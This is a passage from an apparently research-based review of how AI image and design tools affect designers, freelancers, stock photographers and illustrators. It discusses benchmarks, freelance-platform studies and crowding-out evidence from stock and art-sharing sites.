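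An AI system receives the brief and files and works alone. Trained evaluators then compare its files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

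When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, equivalent to six out of 240. According to the benchmark's results page, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, about 46 per cent of these early failures involved amateurish quality, 36 per cent involved incomplete work, and 15 per cent involved files that contradicted one another, as when a house changed shape between views. Some projects failed for more than one reason. The few successes included logos and advertising images.

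Scores rose quickly over the next nine months. The table shows the best results in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

| AI system | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

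The first figure published for Fable 5 was 16.1 per cent. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, it covered only 218 of the projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. More capable models have come out since July, so 15.8 per cent is probably too low for the best systems available at the end of 2026.

The rise came from changes in the test setup as well as better models. The launch tests allowed $30 of computing per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave each system up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second AI that criticised each draft and sent it back for revision. A client with patience and technical help could reproduce this setup, but someone typing a request into a chatbot would probably get worse results.

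The automation rate combines all the fields, so it is not the share of graphic design or architecture projects that AI can complete. The Center for AI Safety gives three Fable 5 projects as examples: the floor plan and bathroom, a jewellery design and an animated advertisement. It judges that none would pass as finished work, although the floor plans were visibly more accurate than those of weaker models.

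The bathroom project also shows why a client might still need someone with training. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. Someone who looked only at the picture would have been satisfied. The Center for AI Safety found that an automated judge made similar mistakes, passing 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent. On a real building project, a client might discover such an error only after a contractor had priced the work.

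If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on every attempt, computing would have cost about $950 per accepted project, more than the freelancers charged on average. Actual spending was lower, because the Center set the limit high enough that not too many attempts would reach it. But a client would still have to pick out the one acceptable result from about six, and paying a designer to do this would use up part of the saving.

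The benchmark is easier than real commissions in some ways. The freelancers who sold the projects supplied briefs and files containing everything needed for the work, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client. They also excluded physical work such as local photography, so the benchmark has no weddings or product shoots. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tasks on such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could automate whole digital professions.

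The benchmark is harder in another way, because the AI must equal a professional, while many clients would accept something worse if it cost far less. The AI must also finish without help, so the benchmark counts a nearly acceptable draft as a failure even if a freelancer could repair it in one hour instead of spending eleven hours making the product from scratch. The automation rate could therefore stay low while designers' hours per project fell substantially.

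AI has also had partial success in tests on office work. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models averaged 65 per cent of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong's 2026 follow-up, entitled *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The average scores combine design with tasks such as writing articles, so they are only loosely relevant to graphic designers.

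### Blind comparisons of finished designs

AI does much better when people judge only the look of the result. Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) uses real client briefs from Contra, a marketplace for freelancers. Voters see two designs for a brief without knowing who or what made them and choose the one they prefer. Contra Labs uses the votes to calculate Elo ratings, in which the gap between two competitors' ratings gives the odds that one will beat the other.

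| Entrant | Elo rating | Share of votes won |
|---|---|---|
| Gestalt, an AI system listed as "stealth" | 1931 | 90% |
| Human designers | 1739 | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1713 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1691 | 73% |

Human designers lead Fable 5.2 by 26 points. On the standard Elo formula, voters would choose the human design with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−26/400)) ≈ 0.54

or 54 times in 100, which is close to a coin toss. The same formula gives Gestalt about a 75 per cent chance of beating the human design.

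One Claude model wins 73 per cent of votes here, while its predecessor completed only 15.8 per cent of the Remote Labor Index. The two figures come from different models and projects, and they measure different things. The share of votes presumably includes wins against weaker AI systems, whereas the automation rate counts only work that equals a professional's. Voters also compare what they can see, but an evaluator who opens the files can find a missing page or a 3D model that does not match its picture.

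Blind votes are a poor guide to a set of packaging files that a printer has to use, but a better guide to a single social media graphic, where the client may care only about what is visible. The results also depend on who votes, because a professional designer, the client and the client's customers may want different things from the same design.

AI also produces good-looking designs more easily than distinctive ones. Pipeline Mag's *AI Models Beat Humans on the Design Brief* (2026), an AI-written article about a benchmark of 15 models, reports that every model met more than 90 per cent of the criteria in the briefs and that the best did better than the human reference. But the models' designs resembled one another more than they resembled human work. Eisenmann and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o's images were inventive on average but relatively uniform. Voting on one pair of designs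 at a time would not reveal this uniformity. A company would notice it when its new website looked like its competitor's, which could be a reason to hire a designer, at least for companies that depend on standing out.

Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* reports that US adults recognised images from early versions of Midjourney as AI-generated about 71 per cent of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54 per cent, close to guessing. An advertiser who wants a generic picture of people in an office can therefore use a generated image instead of a photograph and expect many viewers not to notice. Detection rates do not show which images viewers prefer, and neither detection nor preference settles whether a hotel can advertise its rooms with pictures of rooms that do not exist. Where a picture has to show a particular person, product or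 event, someone still has to photograph it or supply earlier photographs.

### Why these results do not measure employment

A percentage saving on one task is a much smaller percentage of a designer's whole job. If a designer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on edits like those in the Figma trial, a 17 per cent saving comes to 1.7 hours, or about 4 per cent of the week. This assumes that the time saved isn't lost when colleagues review the design and ask for changes, which Stewart and colleagues suggest future field studies should check.

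How the 1.7 hours saved are used depends on people outside the experiment. The designer might take on more projects, spend longer on each one or go home earlier, and an employer with many designers might hire one fewer. The trial also cannot show how much more work clients would order if prices fell.

A passed test leaves the same gap. Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called autoflation, which is the percentage fall in the cost of a fixed set of projects when each one goes to the cheapest method that works:

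autoflation = 1 − (cost using the cheapest acceptable method ÷ cost using people only)

If three projects cost $200 each and an AI can complete one acceptably for $50, the total falls from $600 to $450, so autoflation is 25 per cent. Designers would lose a third of this work if clients ordered only those three projects. But the measure holds the set of projects fixed, and a client who saved $150 might commission a fourth that AI could not do. It also assumes that clients know in advance which project to give to the AI.

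Designers can also lose work to AI that would fail a test of the same task. A client may cancel a commission because the software looks good enough, and be disappointed only later, or may never compare its output with what a designer would have made. Employers may postpone hiring because they expect the next model to be better. Conversely, a company may have a tool that could do the job but keep paying its designer, because nobody has time to learn the tool or because the company wants someone to answer for the result. Researchers can look for the effects of such decisions in the jobs that clients post and the prices they pay on freelance platforms.

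## Demand for designers on freelance platforms

Clients use freelance platforms such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com to hire people for single jobs. A client posts a description and a budget, freelancers bid, and the client chooses one. Each step leaves a dated record, so researchers can count how many design jobs clients offered, and how many designers got them, before and after image generators came out in 2022. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) cites an estimate that 8.5 million people worldwide had found work this way by 2020, 2.3 million of them full-time.

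Changes in demand appear early on these platforms because a client can stop buying without dismissing anyone. An employer whose software can make banner advertisements still needs its staff designer for other tasks, but a client who used to pay a freelancer for each banner need not post the next job. Hui, Reshef and Zhou give much the same reason for studying Upwork in *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings summary of their research for policymakers.

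Most of the jobs are small and remote. On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, the median post offered at most $168 and attracted 13 bids, and only about 1 per cent of jobs had to be done in person. The evidence therefore concerns graphic designers and 3D modellers much more than wedding photographers or architects running building projects. A fall in posts may also overstate the loss of human design work, because some clients may be giving the work to staff designers who have become faster.

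### A logo maker before generative AI

Before the current image generators existed, a platform that ran design contests introduced an AI system that made logos. In these contests, clients describe what they want and designers submit competing entries. Lysyakov and Viswanathan studied the effects in *Threatened by AI* (2023). According to the summary in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the number of contests for simple, lower-tier logos fell, less able designers left the platform, and more able ones moved to higher-tier logo contests or other kinds of design.

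Someone who interviewed only the designers still on the platform might therefore have concluded that the tool had improved their jobs. But even those who moved up to the better contests now faced more competition for each contest's limited prize.

The logo maker produced only logos, so designers who gave up cheap logo work could still enter contests for many other kinds of design, such as posters or packaging. Image generators can do a passable job of many of these too, so moving to another kind of design probably offers less protection now.

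### Jobs and earnings on Upwork

To measure the effect of image generators on individual freelancers, Hui and colleagues downloaded the work histories of people with active Upwork profiles in April 2023. They kept the roughly 85 per cent who offered services in a single occupation, which left about 81,000 for the analysis of image work. They compared freelancers who sold design or image work with those in less affected occupations, such as data entry and video editing, and excluded writers because ChatGPT affected them separately.

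After April 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, the affected freelancers started 2.1 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 per cent less than would be expected from the comparison group. Both results are statistically significant, though the margin of error for the loss in earnings runs from about 1.5 to about 9 per cent. The Brookings article gives the same figures, rounded to 2 and 5 per cent.

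These losses are small in absolute terms because most people in the sample did little work on Upwork. The average freelancer started 0.42 jobs a month and earned $230, so a 5.2 per cent loss comes to about $12 a month. Most of the change came from more months with no new job. The chance of getting at least one job in a month fell by 1.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 24 per cent. Among freelancers who got work in a given month, earnings fell by 2.8 per cent, but that drop could be due to chance.

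The percentages are approximate. About three-quarters of the monthly records are zeros, which have no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine instead. Its results can be read as percentages only when the underlying numbers are fairly large. Other statistical methods gave broadly similar results, as did comparing the designers with themselves a year earlier.

The study period is also unclear. Hui and colleagues say they focus on the 16 months from January 2022 to April 2023. But their image data contain about 18.5 monthly records per freelancer, and their chart for image work starts in 2021, so this part of the analysis must include some earlier months. The extra months probably improve the analysis, because four months before the release would be a short period for checking that the two groups had been following similar trends.

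### Whether experience protected designers

Good designers with long records might be expected to keep their clients while beginners lost theirs. Hui and colleagues found no sign of this. For image work, they estimated how the effect varied with x, the freelancer's earnings on Upwork before April 2022, in dollars:

change in monthly jobs ≈ 0.054 − 0.011 × asinh(x)

Here asinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is close to the natural logarithm of 2x. The formula gives almost no change in jobs for a designer who had earned $100, and a fall of about 5.5 per cent for one who had earned $10,000. For the second designer, the matching formula for income gives a fall of about 15 per cent. The article's text puts the extra loss at 1.1 per cent of jobs for each 1 per cent increase in past earnings, but its table implies only about 0.8 per cent for each doubling.

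This pattern may be partly mechanical, since designers who rarely worked on Upwork had little work to lose. Other measures of quality give mixed results. Designers with higher success rates lost more, as did those whose past clients had asked for more experienced people. The number of past jobs, the hourly rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge made no clear difference. An earlier version by Hui and colleagues, from August 2023, split designers at median past earnings and found much starker results, with the upper half losing a further 7 per cent of jobs and 14 per cent of income.

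The Brookings article says that high-skill freelancers were "disproportionately affected", but the research article calls the evidence for this suggestive. The more cautious wording fits the mixed results better. A good record does not seem to have protected designers on Upwork in 2022, but it is less certain that it made things worse for them.

Hui and colleagues suggest that weaker freelancers may have gained more from using the tools, as the product managers did in the Figma trial. Top freelancers may also have suffered because they kept their prices up when a cheap substitute arrived. The study has no data on who used AI, so it cannot separate these explanations.

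Closed accounts are another possible reason. The sample excludes designers who deleted their profiles before April 2023. If weaker designers left Upwork as they had left the logo contests, the sample would miss the largest losses at the bottom of the market. The estimated average effect would then be too small, and experienced designers would look worse off by comparison than they were. However, some designers may have taken fewer jobs because they had found better work elsewhere. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that freelancers rarely use several platforms at once, but that research dates from 2017.

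### Posts for graphic design and 3D modelling

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing freelancers by counting the jobs that clients post. Demirci and colleagues collected about 1.39 million posts from a large, unnamed platform, covering July 2021 to July 2023. Clients label each post with the skills they need, and an algorithm grouped skills that often appeared in the same posts. The resulting groups included graphic design, with about 319,000 posts, and 3D modelling, with about 78,000. The 3D modelling posts cover some work for architects, since their common labels include AutoCAD, building architecture and interior design.

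They then compared weekly posts in these two groups with posts for data entry, audio and video work, country by country. The period after the release begins on 20 July 2022, the date they use for the first public release of a major image generator. The estimated change in the logarithm of posts was −0.186, which converts to a percentage as follows:

1 − e^(−0.186) ≈ 0.17

or 17 per cent fewer posts than the comparison work would predict. The journal version, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, kept this figure.

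An article by Zhu on the website of Imperial College London gives the fall as 13 per cent for the same kinds of work. The working paper reports both a fall of 17 per cent over the whole period to July 2023 and a fall of 13 per cent if the data stop at the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The article may also draw on an earlier draft, because it mentions 1.73 million posts instead of 1.39 million. In either case, both figures come from the same research and do not contradict each other. The technology news site DIGIT wrongly reported 13 per cent as the fall in data entry, video and audio jobs, which were the comparison group.

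The estimate depends somewhat on the statistical method. Demirci and colleagues tried four methods, and the table shows their results converted into percentage falls in posts over the whole period.

| Method | Both groups | Graphic design | 3D modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard difference-in-differences | 17% | 18% | 16% |
| Negative binomial, a model for counts | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna, which lets effects vary over time and between groups | 10% | 17% | 3% (not significant) |
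| Synthetic, which reweights the comparison work to fit earlier trends | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Estimates of the fall in graphic design posts range from 12 to 18 per cent across all methods. The result for 3D modelling is less stable and harder to explain. An image generator in 2022 could replace some renderings but could not produce an AutoCAD drawing or an editable 3D model. If posts for 3D work did fall nearly as much as posts for graphic design, something other than image generators may have reduced both.

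Another difficulty is that graphic design's share of all posts on the platform was higher after 20 July 2022 than before, as the table shows.

| Type of work | Share before | Share after | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | 22.15% | 24.29% | +10% |
| 3D modelling | 5.45% | 5.95% | +9% |
| Data entry | 8.45% | 8.82% | +4% |
| Video | 2.86% | 3.63% | +27% |
| Audio | 0.87% | 1.06% | +22% |

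Combining these shares with the totals for the whole period gives roughly 178,000 graphic design posts before the release date and 141,000 after it. Posts for the three comparison types fell from roughly 98,000 to 79,000. Both fell by about a fifth, so the ratio of design posts to comparison posts fell by only 1 per cent.

A 17 per cent relative fall is compatible with these totals because the main estimate gives each country and each type of work equal weight. Posts for audio work in a small country count as much as posts for data entry in the United States, so multiplying the 17 per cent by the number of design posts would not give the number of jobs lost. The working paper includes a check with all countries added together for ChatGPT's effect on writing and coding, and the fall persisted. It does not include this check for image work.

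The shares also vary with the choice of comparison. Graphic design posts rose by 5 per cent relative to data entry alone but fell by 14 per cent relative to video alone. Neither comparison is ideal. Language models may have taken over some data entry work after November 2022, which would make demand for design look stronger than it was. Demand for video may have been growing for unrelated reasons, which would make design look weaker.

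To check whether the groups were already moving apart, Demirci and colleagues ran the analysis as if the image generators had come out in January 2022, and found no effect. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't rule out another change in mid-2022. The statistical significance is also doubtful because the analysis has only five types of work, which is very few for estimating a margin of error.

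### A third study finds no clear effect

Liu and colleagues studied 1.6 million jobs posted on a leading platform between September 2021 and August 2023. Their main subject was ChatGPT, so they analysed image work in an appendix. They grouped jobs needing similar skills into small submarkets, then compared image-related submarkets with those whose skills had little to do with language models. They found no significant change in the number of posts, bids or completed transactions in image work.

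This study may well use the same platform as Demirci and colleagues. Neither team names its source, but one found 2,719 skill labels and the other 2,712, over almost the same two years. Liu and colleagues found that posts in the submarkets most related to language models fell by about 20 per cent after ChatGPT's release, while Demirci and colleagues found a 21 per cent fall for writing and coding. This makes it unlikely that either team's method was too weak to detect a large change. The two teams grouped jobs in quite different ways, and their results agree on text work but not on image work.

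The null result also has weaknesses. In their first test, Liu and colleagues measured the effect only from July to November 2022, which gave clients just a few months to start using the tools. Their second test ran to August 2023 but used the whole period before ChatGPT's release as the baseline, although image generators had been public since July 2022. Any work designers had lost by November would lower that baseline and hide part of the effect. Their definition of image work may also be too broad. They counted a job as image-related if it carried any label for image output, so a request for a whole website with some graphics could fall into the same group as a request for a logo.

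### Why the estimates differ

The three studies measured different things against different comparisons.

| What the researchers counted | Comparison | Start of the "after" period | Change in image work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs started by each freelancer | Freelancers in less affected occupations | After April 2022 | −2.1% |
| Posts per week in each country | Data entry, audio and video | 20 July 2022 | −17% |
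| Posts per month in each submarket | Work unrelated to language models | July 2022, then December 2022 | No significant change |

The 2 and 17 per cent figures differ partly because the first counts jobs and the second counts posts. Many posts never lead to a hire. Demirci and colleagues found that clients awarded as few as a quarter of them. If the clients who turned to AI were mostly those who used to browse the bids and hire nobody, posts would fall much more than paid work. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text work, where posts fell by about 20 per cent after ChatGPT's release but completed jobs fell by only about 10 per cent.

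The gap widens further when designers leave the platform. Suppose 100 designers share 100 jobs a month, clients then order 10 fewer, and 8 designers close their accounts. The remaining 92 share 90 jobs, or 0.98 each. Total work has fallen by 10 per cent, but the average for the remaining designers has fallen by only 2 per cent.

Hui and colleagues' early starting date also makes their average effect smaller. They counted from April 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, but Demirci and colleagues date its general release to September. Few clients could have replaced a designer with the tool in the first few months of Hui's "after" period. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that the early date is conservative, and they report that the losses grew over time.

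The gap between 17 per cent and no clear effect is harder to explain, particularly if both results come from the same platform. The most likely reason is the choice of comparison work, since swapping video for data entry reverses the sign in the raw totals. How the researchers grouped the jobs probably contributed too. Demand for freelance designers probably fell somewhat in the first year of image generators, since the Upwork data, which follow individual people, also suggest a fall. But the 17 per cent figure is too uncertain to measure how much work designers lost.

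### Which jobs clients stopped posting

Cheap, simple jobs seem most likely to have disappeared first. This happened in the logo contests, and there is similar evidence from text work. Liu and colleagues found that job posts fell by about 26 per cent in low-budget submarkets and 17 per cent in high-budget ones. Demirci and colleagues found that, after ChatGPT's release, repeat clients offered about 6 per cent more for the writing and coding jobs they still posted, and that those jobs attracted about 9 per cent more bids. Neither team reports equivalent figures for design.

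The average budget can rise without any freelancer being paid more. If a client used to post one $50 job and one $250 job, and now does the first with software, the average budget rises from $150 to $250. But the remaining job pays no more than before, and freelancers as a group have lost $50. More bids per post also lower each bidder's chance of getting the work.

The loss of small jobs seems to conflict with the finding that experienced Upwork designers lost at least as much as others. Both could be true if experienced designers also took many of the small jobs, which is plausible on a site where the average freelancer started fewer than one job every two months. Another possibility is that beginners lost the most and left before Hui and colleagues collected their data. Researchers would need to follow designers from their first bid, including those who quit, to determine which explanation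 is right.

### Evidence since 2023

Most of the platform data end in 2023, when image generators were much worse than they are now and no system could deliver a complete, editable set of designs from a client's brief. The data in the Brookings article cover only the first six to eight months after each release. Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* describes a larger study of more than 3 million posts, from about a year before ChatGPT to a year after it. One of the researchers said that the results did not show the wave of job losses that people had feared, but this study's data also end well before the current tools appeared.

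The early results could therefore understate or overstate the losses in 2026. Hui and colleagues expected the losses to grow as the tools improved and more clients adopted them. Liu and colleagues suggest demand may instead follow a U-shaped path, falling at first and then recovering as freelancers learn new skills and clients find out which jobs still need a person. Better tools make growing losses more likely for simple images. A recovery would require clients to be disappointed with AI or to spend the money they save on more design work, and neither appears in nine months of data.

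Some recent evidence from outside the platforms is more encouraging. Adobe's *How AI is redistributing creative work* (2026) reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose by 8 per cent between September 2025 and April 2026. Adobe sells design software with built-in generative AI, so it has an interest in showing that AI and creative hiring can grow together. The figure has no comparison group, and because it covers only seven months, seasonal changes in hiring could affect it.

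Even if the 8 per cent figure is right, demand for freelancers could have fallen over the same months. A company that hires a designer who is quick with AI may no longer need the five freelancers who made its social media graphics. Adobe itself reports that AI is taking over smaller projects of this kind with work that is acceptable but unremarkable. To find out whether staff, software or both are replacing freelancers, researchers would need to track the same companies' spending on all three.

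## Competition between human-made and AI-made images on stock and art sites

Stock photography sites sell finished pictures, so photographs and AI-made images can compete directly in the same search results. Researchers can count the uploads of each kind and estimate how many sell. Art-sharing sites, where illustrators show work to attract paying followers, provide similar data. Researchers can use these data to detect crowding out, in which human makers produce less, sell less or leave a market because AI-made work has entered it.

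### How stock photography pays

Buyers of stock images usually pay a monthly subscription to use a set number of pictures. On the large, unnamed site studied in *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), the seller receives 33 per cent of the net price of each licence. If a $30 plan covers ten pictures, each costs the buyer $3 and earns the seller about $1 for every month of use.

Every picture in Goldberg and Lam's data has the same price, and Getty Images, iStock and Adobe Stock also price most of their pictures uniformly. A photographer who hires a model and travels to a beach therefore earns no more per licence than someone who generates a similar picture with AI. The photographer can't undercut AI images or charge extra for a real scene, so income depends on how many pictures sell. In the same data, 73 per cent of images had no sales. Buyers also prefer pictures that nobody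 else has used, so a photographer has to keep uploading new ones.

### A stock site that admitted AI images

In December 2022 the site announced it would accept AI-made images, and the policy took effect six months later. Sellers had to label any image made wholly or partly with AI, and the site suspended the accounts of people it caught lying. Mainly because of copyright, it did not accept AI images that featured real brands or were meant for news and other editorial uses.

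Goldberg and Lam used this ban to create a control group. They collected about 3.3 million images from 62,000 sellers and sorted them into 1,841 small markets, each defined by a search term. The terms included 395 brand names, such as Starbucks and Chanel. They used difference-in-differences to compare changes in the other markets with changes in the brand-name markets.

The table shows the estimated effects from the seventh month after the announcement, along with figures from a revised version of the research, which Goldberg (2026) presented a year later in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*.

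| Change where the site allowed AI images | 2025 introduction | 2025 results, converted | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images | +78% | +119% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +88% | +89% | +47% |
| Active sellers not using AI | −23% | −22% | −29% |
| New human-made images | about 800 fewer a month | −20% | −15% |
| Total sales | +39% | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | a substantial fall | −32% | −28% |

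The widely repeated figures of 78 per cent for new images and 39 per cent for sales are too low. Like the estimates for freelance job posts, they are changes in logarithms and need to be converted to percentages. The 0.786 for images converts to 119 per cent, the figure in Goldberg and Lam's own results section, and the 0.390 for sales converts to 48 per cent. Every change has the same direction in both versions of the paper, but some of the sizes differ a lot, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

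The rise in total sales is less certain than the fall in sales of human-made images. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how often. They counted each sold image once, in the month its maker uploaded it. When they instead spread the sales over the following months, sales of human-made images fell by 34 per cent, much as before, but total sales rose by only 13 per cent.

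The fall in sellers not using AI includes people who switched to making AI images and people who stopped uploading but still earn money from old pictures, so it is also not a count of photographers who lost their living.

Brand-name markets are an imperfect comparison. Before the policy, 82 per cent of new images in those markets sold, compared with 24 per cent elsewhere. If photographers moved from ordinary subjects to branded ones to escape the competition, the estimates would exaggerate the loss in human-made images. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with more weight on the brand-name markets whose images looked least like those in the affected markets, and got largely the same results.

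### Why buyers can gain while photographers lose

Suppose buyers in a market used to license 100 human-made pictures a month, earning sellers $1 per picture. Under the converted 2025 estimates, they would now license 148 pictures, 68 of them human-made. Buyers would get 48 more pictures they want at the same price per picture. Sellers of AI images would collect $80, while human makers' income would fall from $100 to $68.

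Human makers sold less partly because they uploaded less, but the share of their new images that sold also fell by 5.6 percentage points, from an average of about a third. The images do not seem to have got worse. Goldberg and Lam trained a model on images from before the policy to predict which ones would sell, and human-made images scored slightly higher on it after the policy. Many buyers therefore seem to have chosen AI images over photographs they would once have licensed. Some may have started generating their own pictures instead, but Goldberg and Lam think this is less likely because buyers use the site partly for its clear sourcing and rights.

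Goldberg and Lam conclude that mostly weaker sellers left. Goldberg told Waikar in an interview that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave" (*When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, 2025). But sales of human-made images became concentrated among fewer sellers, which Goldberg and Lam take as a sign that some of those who left had held a sizeable share of the market. Their quality score is also narrow, because it measures how closely an image resembles what sold before AI arrived.

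Sellers who stayed may have had to work harder for the same income. In the 2026 figures, sales of human-made images fell by 28 per cent and the number of human sellers by 29 per cent, so sales per remaining seller barely changed. Uploads fell by only 15 per cent, so uploads per remaining seller rose by about 20 per cent (0.85 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.20). This calculation is rough, and the average would also rise if the sellers who left had uploaded very little.

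How much buyers benefit depends on how varied the new images are. The 2025 version of Goldberg's paper emphasised greater variety. In the revision, Goldberg reports that AI images cluster heavily around similar characteristics, which may limit their value, and that human makers responded by moving into niches.

### Images of people and niche subjects

The effects differed by subject and by market size. In the table, small markets are those that had 374 images (the median) or fewer before the policy. The percentages are converted from the 2025 estimates.

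| Change | Few or no people | Mostly people | Small markets | Large markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new images | +87% | +145% | +163% | +85% |
| New human-made images | −23% | −17% | −13% | −25% |
| Sellers of human-made images | −24% | −20% | −18% | −25% |
| Sales of human-made images | −31% | −32% | −23% | −38% |
| Share of new human-made images sold | −4.0 points | −6.8 points | −7.2 points | −4.2 points |

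Human makers cut their uploads less in markets for images of people than in other markets. The site requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears in a picture. A photographer can ask the person pictured to sign, but an AI-made figure may resemble a real person who has not signed a release. Goldberg and Lam suggest that photographers use releases to set their work apart, which would give them a reason to stay.

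The protection seems limited, however. AI images increased more in these markets than elsewhere, perhaps because generating an image of a person saves the cost of hiring a human model. Photographers of people kept uploading more than others did, though this difference is only marginally significant. Sales of human-made images still fell about as much as in other markets, and the share that sold fell further.

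Goldberg and Lam describe niche markets as particularly at risk, and small markets did have the largest influx of AI images and the steepest fall in the share of human-made images sold. But human makers' output and total sales fell more in large markets.

The statistical method may explain part of that gap. Goldberg and Lam added one to every count before taking logarithms, so they could include months with no images. This makes percentage changes look smaller where the counts are low, as they are in niche markets.

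### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv is a site for anime- and manga-style art with more than 100 million registered users. Viewing is free, so artists use the site to find people who will pay for subscriptions, commissioned drawings or printed books. In October 2022 the company Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which produced pictures in this style for as little as $10 a month. The next month, about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-made, compared with 4 per cent of new comics. A comic character has to look the same in every panel, and the generator could not reliably produce that consistency.

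Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, compared about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists who had already posted on Pixiv. In the six months to March 2023, illustrators uploaded 10.1 per cent less than expected from the comparison with comic artists. The most prolific 1 per cent of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15 per cent, while the less prolific half increased theirs by about 7 per cent. Kim and colleagues speculate that less experienced illustrators may have used AI to help with sketches or details.

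For illustrators who regularly linked to paid services, the estimated fall in uploads was 14.3 per cent. Much of the extra gap for these commercial illustrators arose because comic artists who linked to paid services increased their uploads by about 12 per cent relative to other comic artists. The illustrators therefore did not necessarily upload 14.3 per cent less than before.

Viewers also paid less attention to illustrations, each of which gained between 28.5 and 32.4 per cent fewer bookmarks a month relative to comics. Artists need viewers to make sales, though bookmarks do not measure income. The estimate may be too high if viewers tired of AI illustrations spent more time on comics, since that would raise bookmarks in the comparison group.

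The losses were largest in franchises with the most AI images relative to earlier posts. For each of the main franchises that artists drew, such as Pokémon, Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. At a ratio of 0.5, or one new AI image for every two illustrations that people used to post, their fitted lines imply that artists uploaded about 7 per cent less and received about 45 per cent fewer bookmarks per picture than they would have with no AI images. The link with bookmarks is strong, but the link with uploads could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

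Some illustrators tried to avoid the competition. The 15 per cent whose usual tags were most popular with AI users began to use those tags less. Illustrators who worked on the most affected franchises began to draw for a wider range of franchises.

### Withdrawal over fear of copying

Artists may upload less because they have lost customers, or because they do not want AI developers to copy their work. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found signs of the second reason on DeviantArt, a large site where artists sell downloads, subscriptions and commissions. On 11 November 2022, DeviantArt launched its own image generator, DreamUp, and by default made its members' art available as training data. It reversed the default two days later, after protests.

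Lin compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 craft artists, who make things such as jewellery and dolls by hand, and excluded anyone who had posted AI art. Digital artists posted 21 per cent fewer works than expected from the comparison. Other statistical methods gave falls of 10 to 19 per cent. The sample includes only artists whose work DeviantArt had featured and omits those who closed their accounts before Lin collected the data.

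Lin also had Instagram records for 1,467 of these artists. The digital artists in this group cut their DeviantArt posts by 24 per cent but did not significantly change their posting on Instagram. Views and downloads per DeviantArt work did not clearly fall, nor did the prices of paid downloads. Lin concludes that artists were withholding work from DeviantArt because of copyright concerns.

The attention figures are imprecise, with a margin of error for views that runs from a loss of about a quarter to a gain of more than a third. The Instagram comparison is more convincing, since an artist who was producing less work would probably have posted less on both Instagram and DeviantArt. It still doesn't show whether artists held back from DeviantArt because they feared copying or because they were generally angry at the site.

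An earlier case on Unsplash is better evidence of withdrawal because it began before AI images were serious competition. Most photographers on Unsplash let anyone use their pictures for free. In August 2020 the site released data on 25,000 nature photographs for uses including commercial AI training. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) compared photographers whose pictures were included with others on the site. The affected photographers left at a higher rate, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads to Unsplash by about 40 per cent but did not post less on Instagram.

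The response on Unsplash grew once capable image generators became widely known, and it was stronger among photographers with professional equipment. Some of them probably worried about helping to train a future competitor. Lost sales can hardly explain the early response.

A site's policy on AI also affects how much artists post. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026) describes research on two visual art platforms, which found that artists became less active on the one that added an AI generator and more active on the one that banned AI art. Their main concerns were being replaced, the poor quality of AI images and copyright. Lin cites an earlier version of this research, in which artists posted 40 to 50 per cent less on the platform with the generator and did not return to their earlier level of posting even after it removed the tool.

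Sellers on the stock site seem to have had both motives. Human-made uploads fell by about 14 per cent in the first six months after the announcement, before the policy took effect, probably because sellers expected worse sales or objected to the policy. The later fall in the share of their images that sold looks more like lost demand. Photographers who leave a site in protest can offer the same pictures elsewhere, but moving does little for their income if buyers everywhere prefer AI images.

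### Artists who adopted AI

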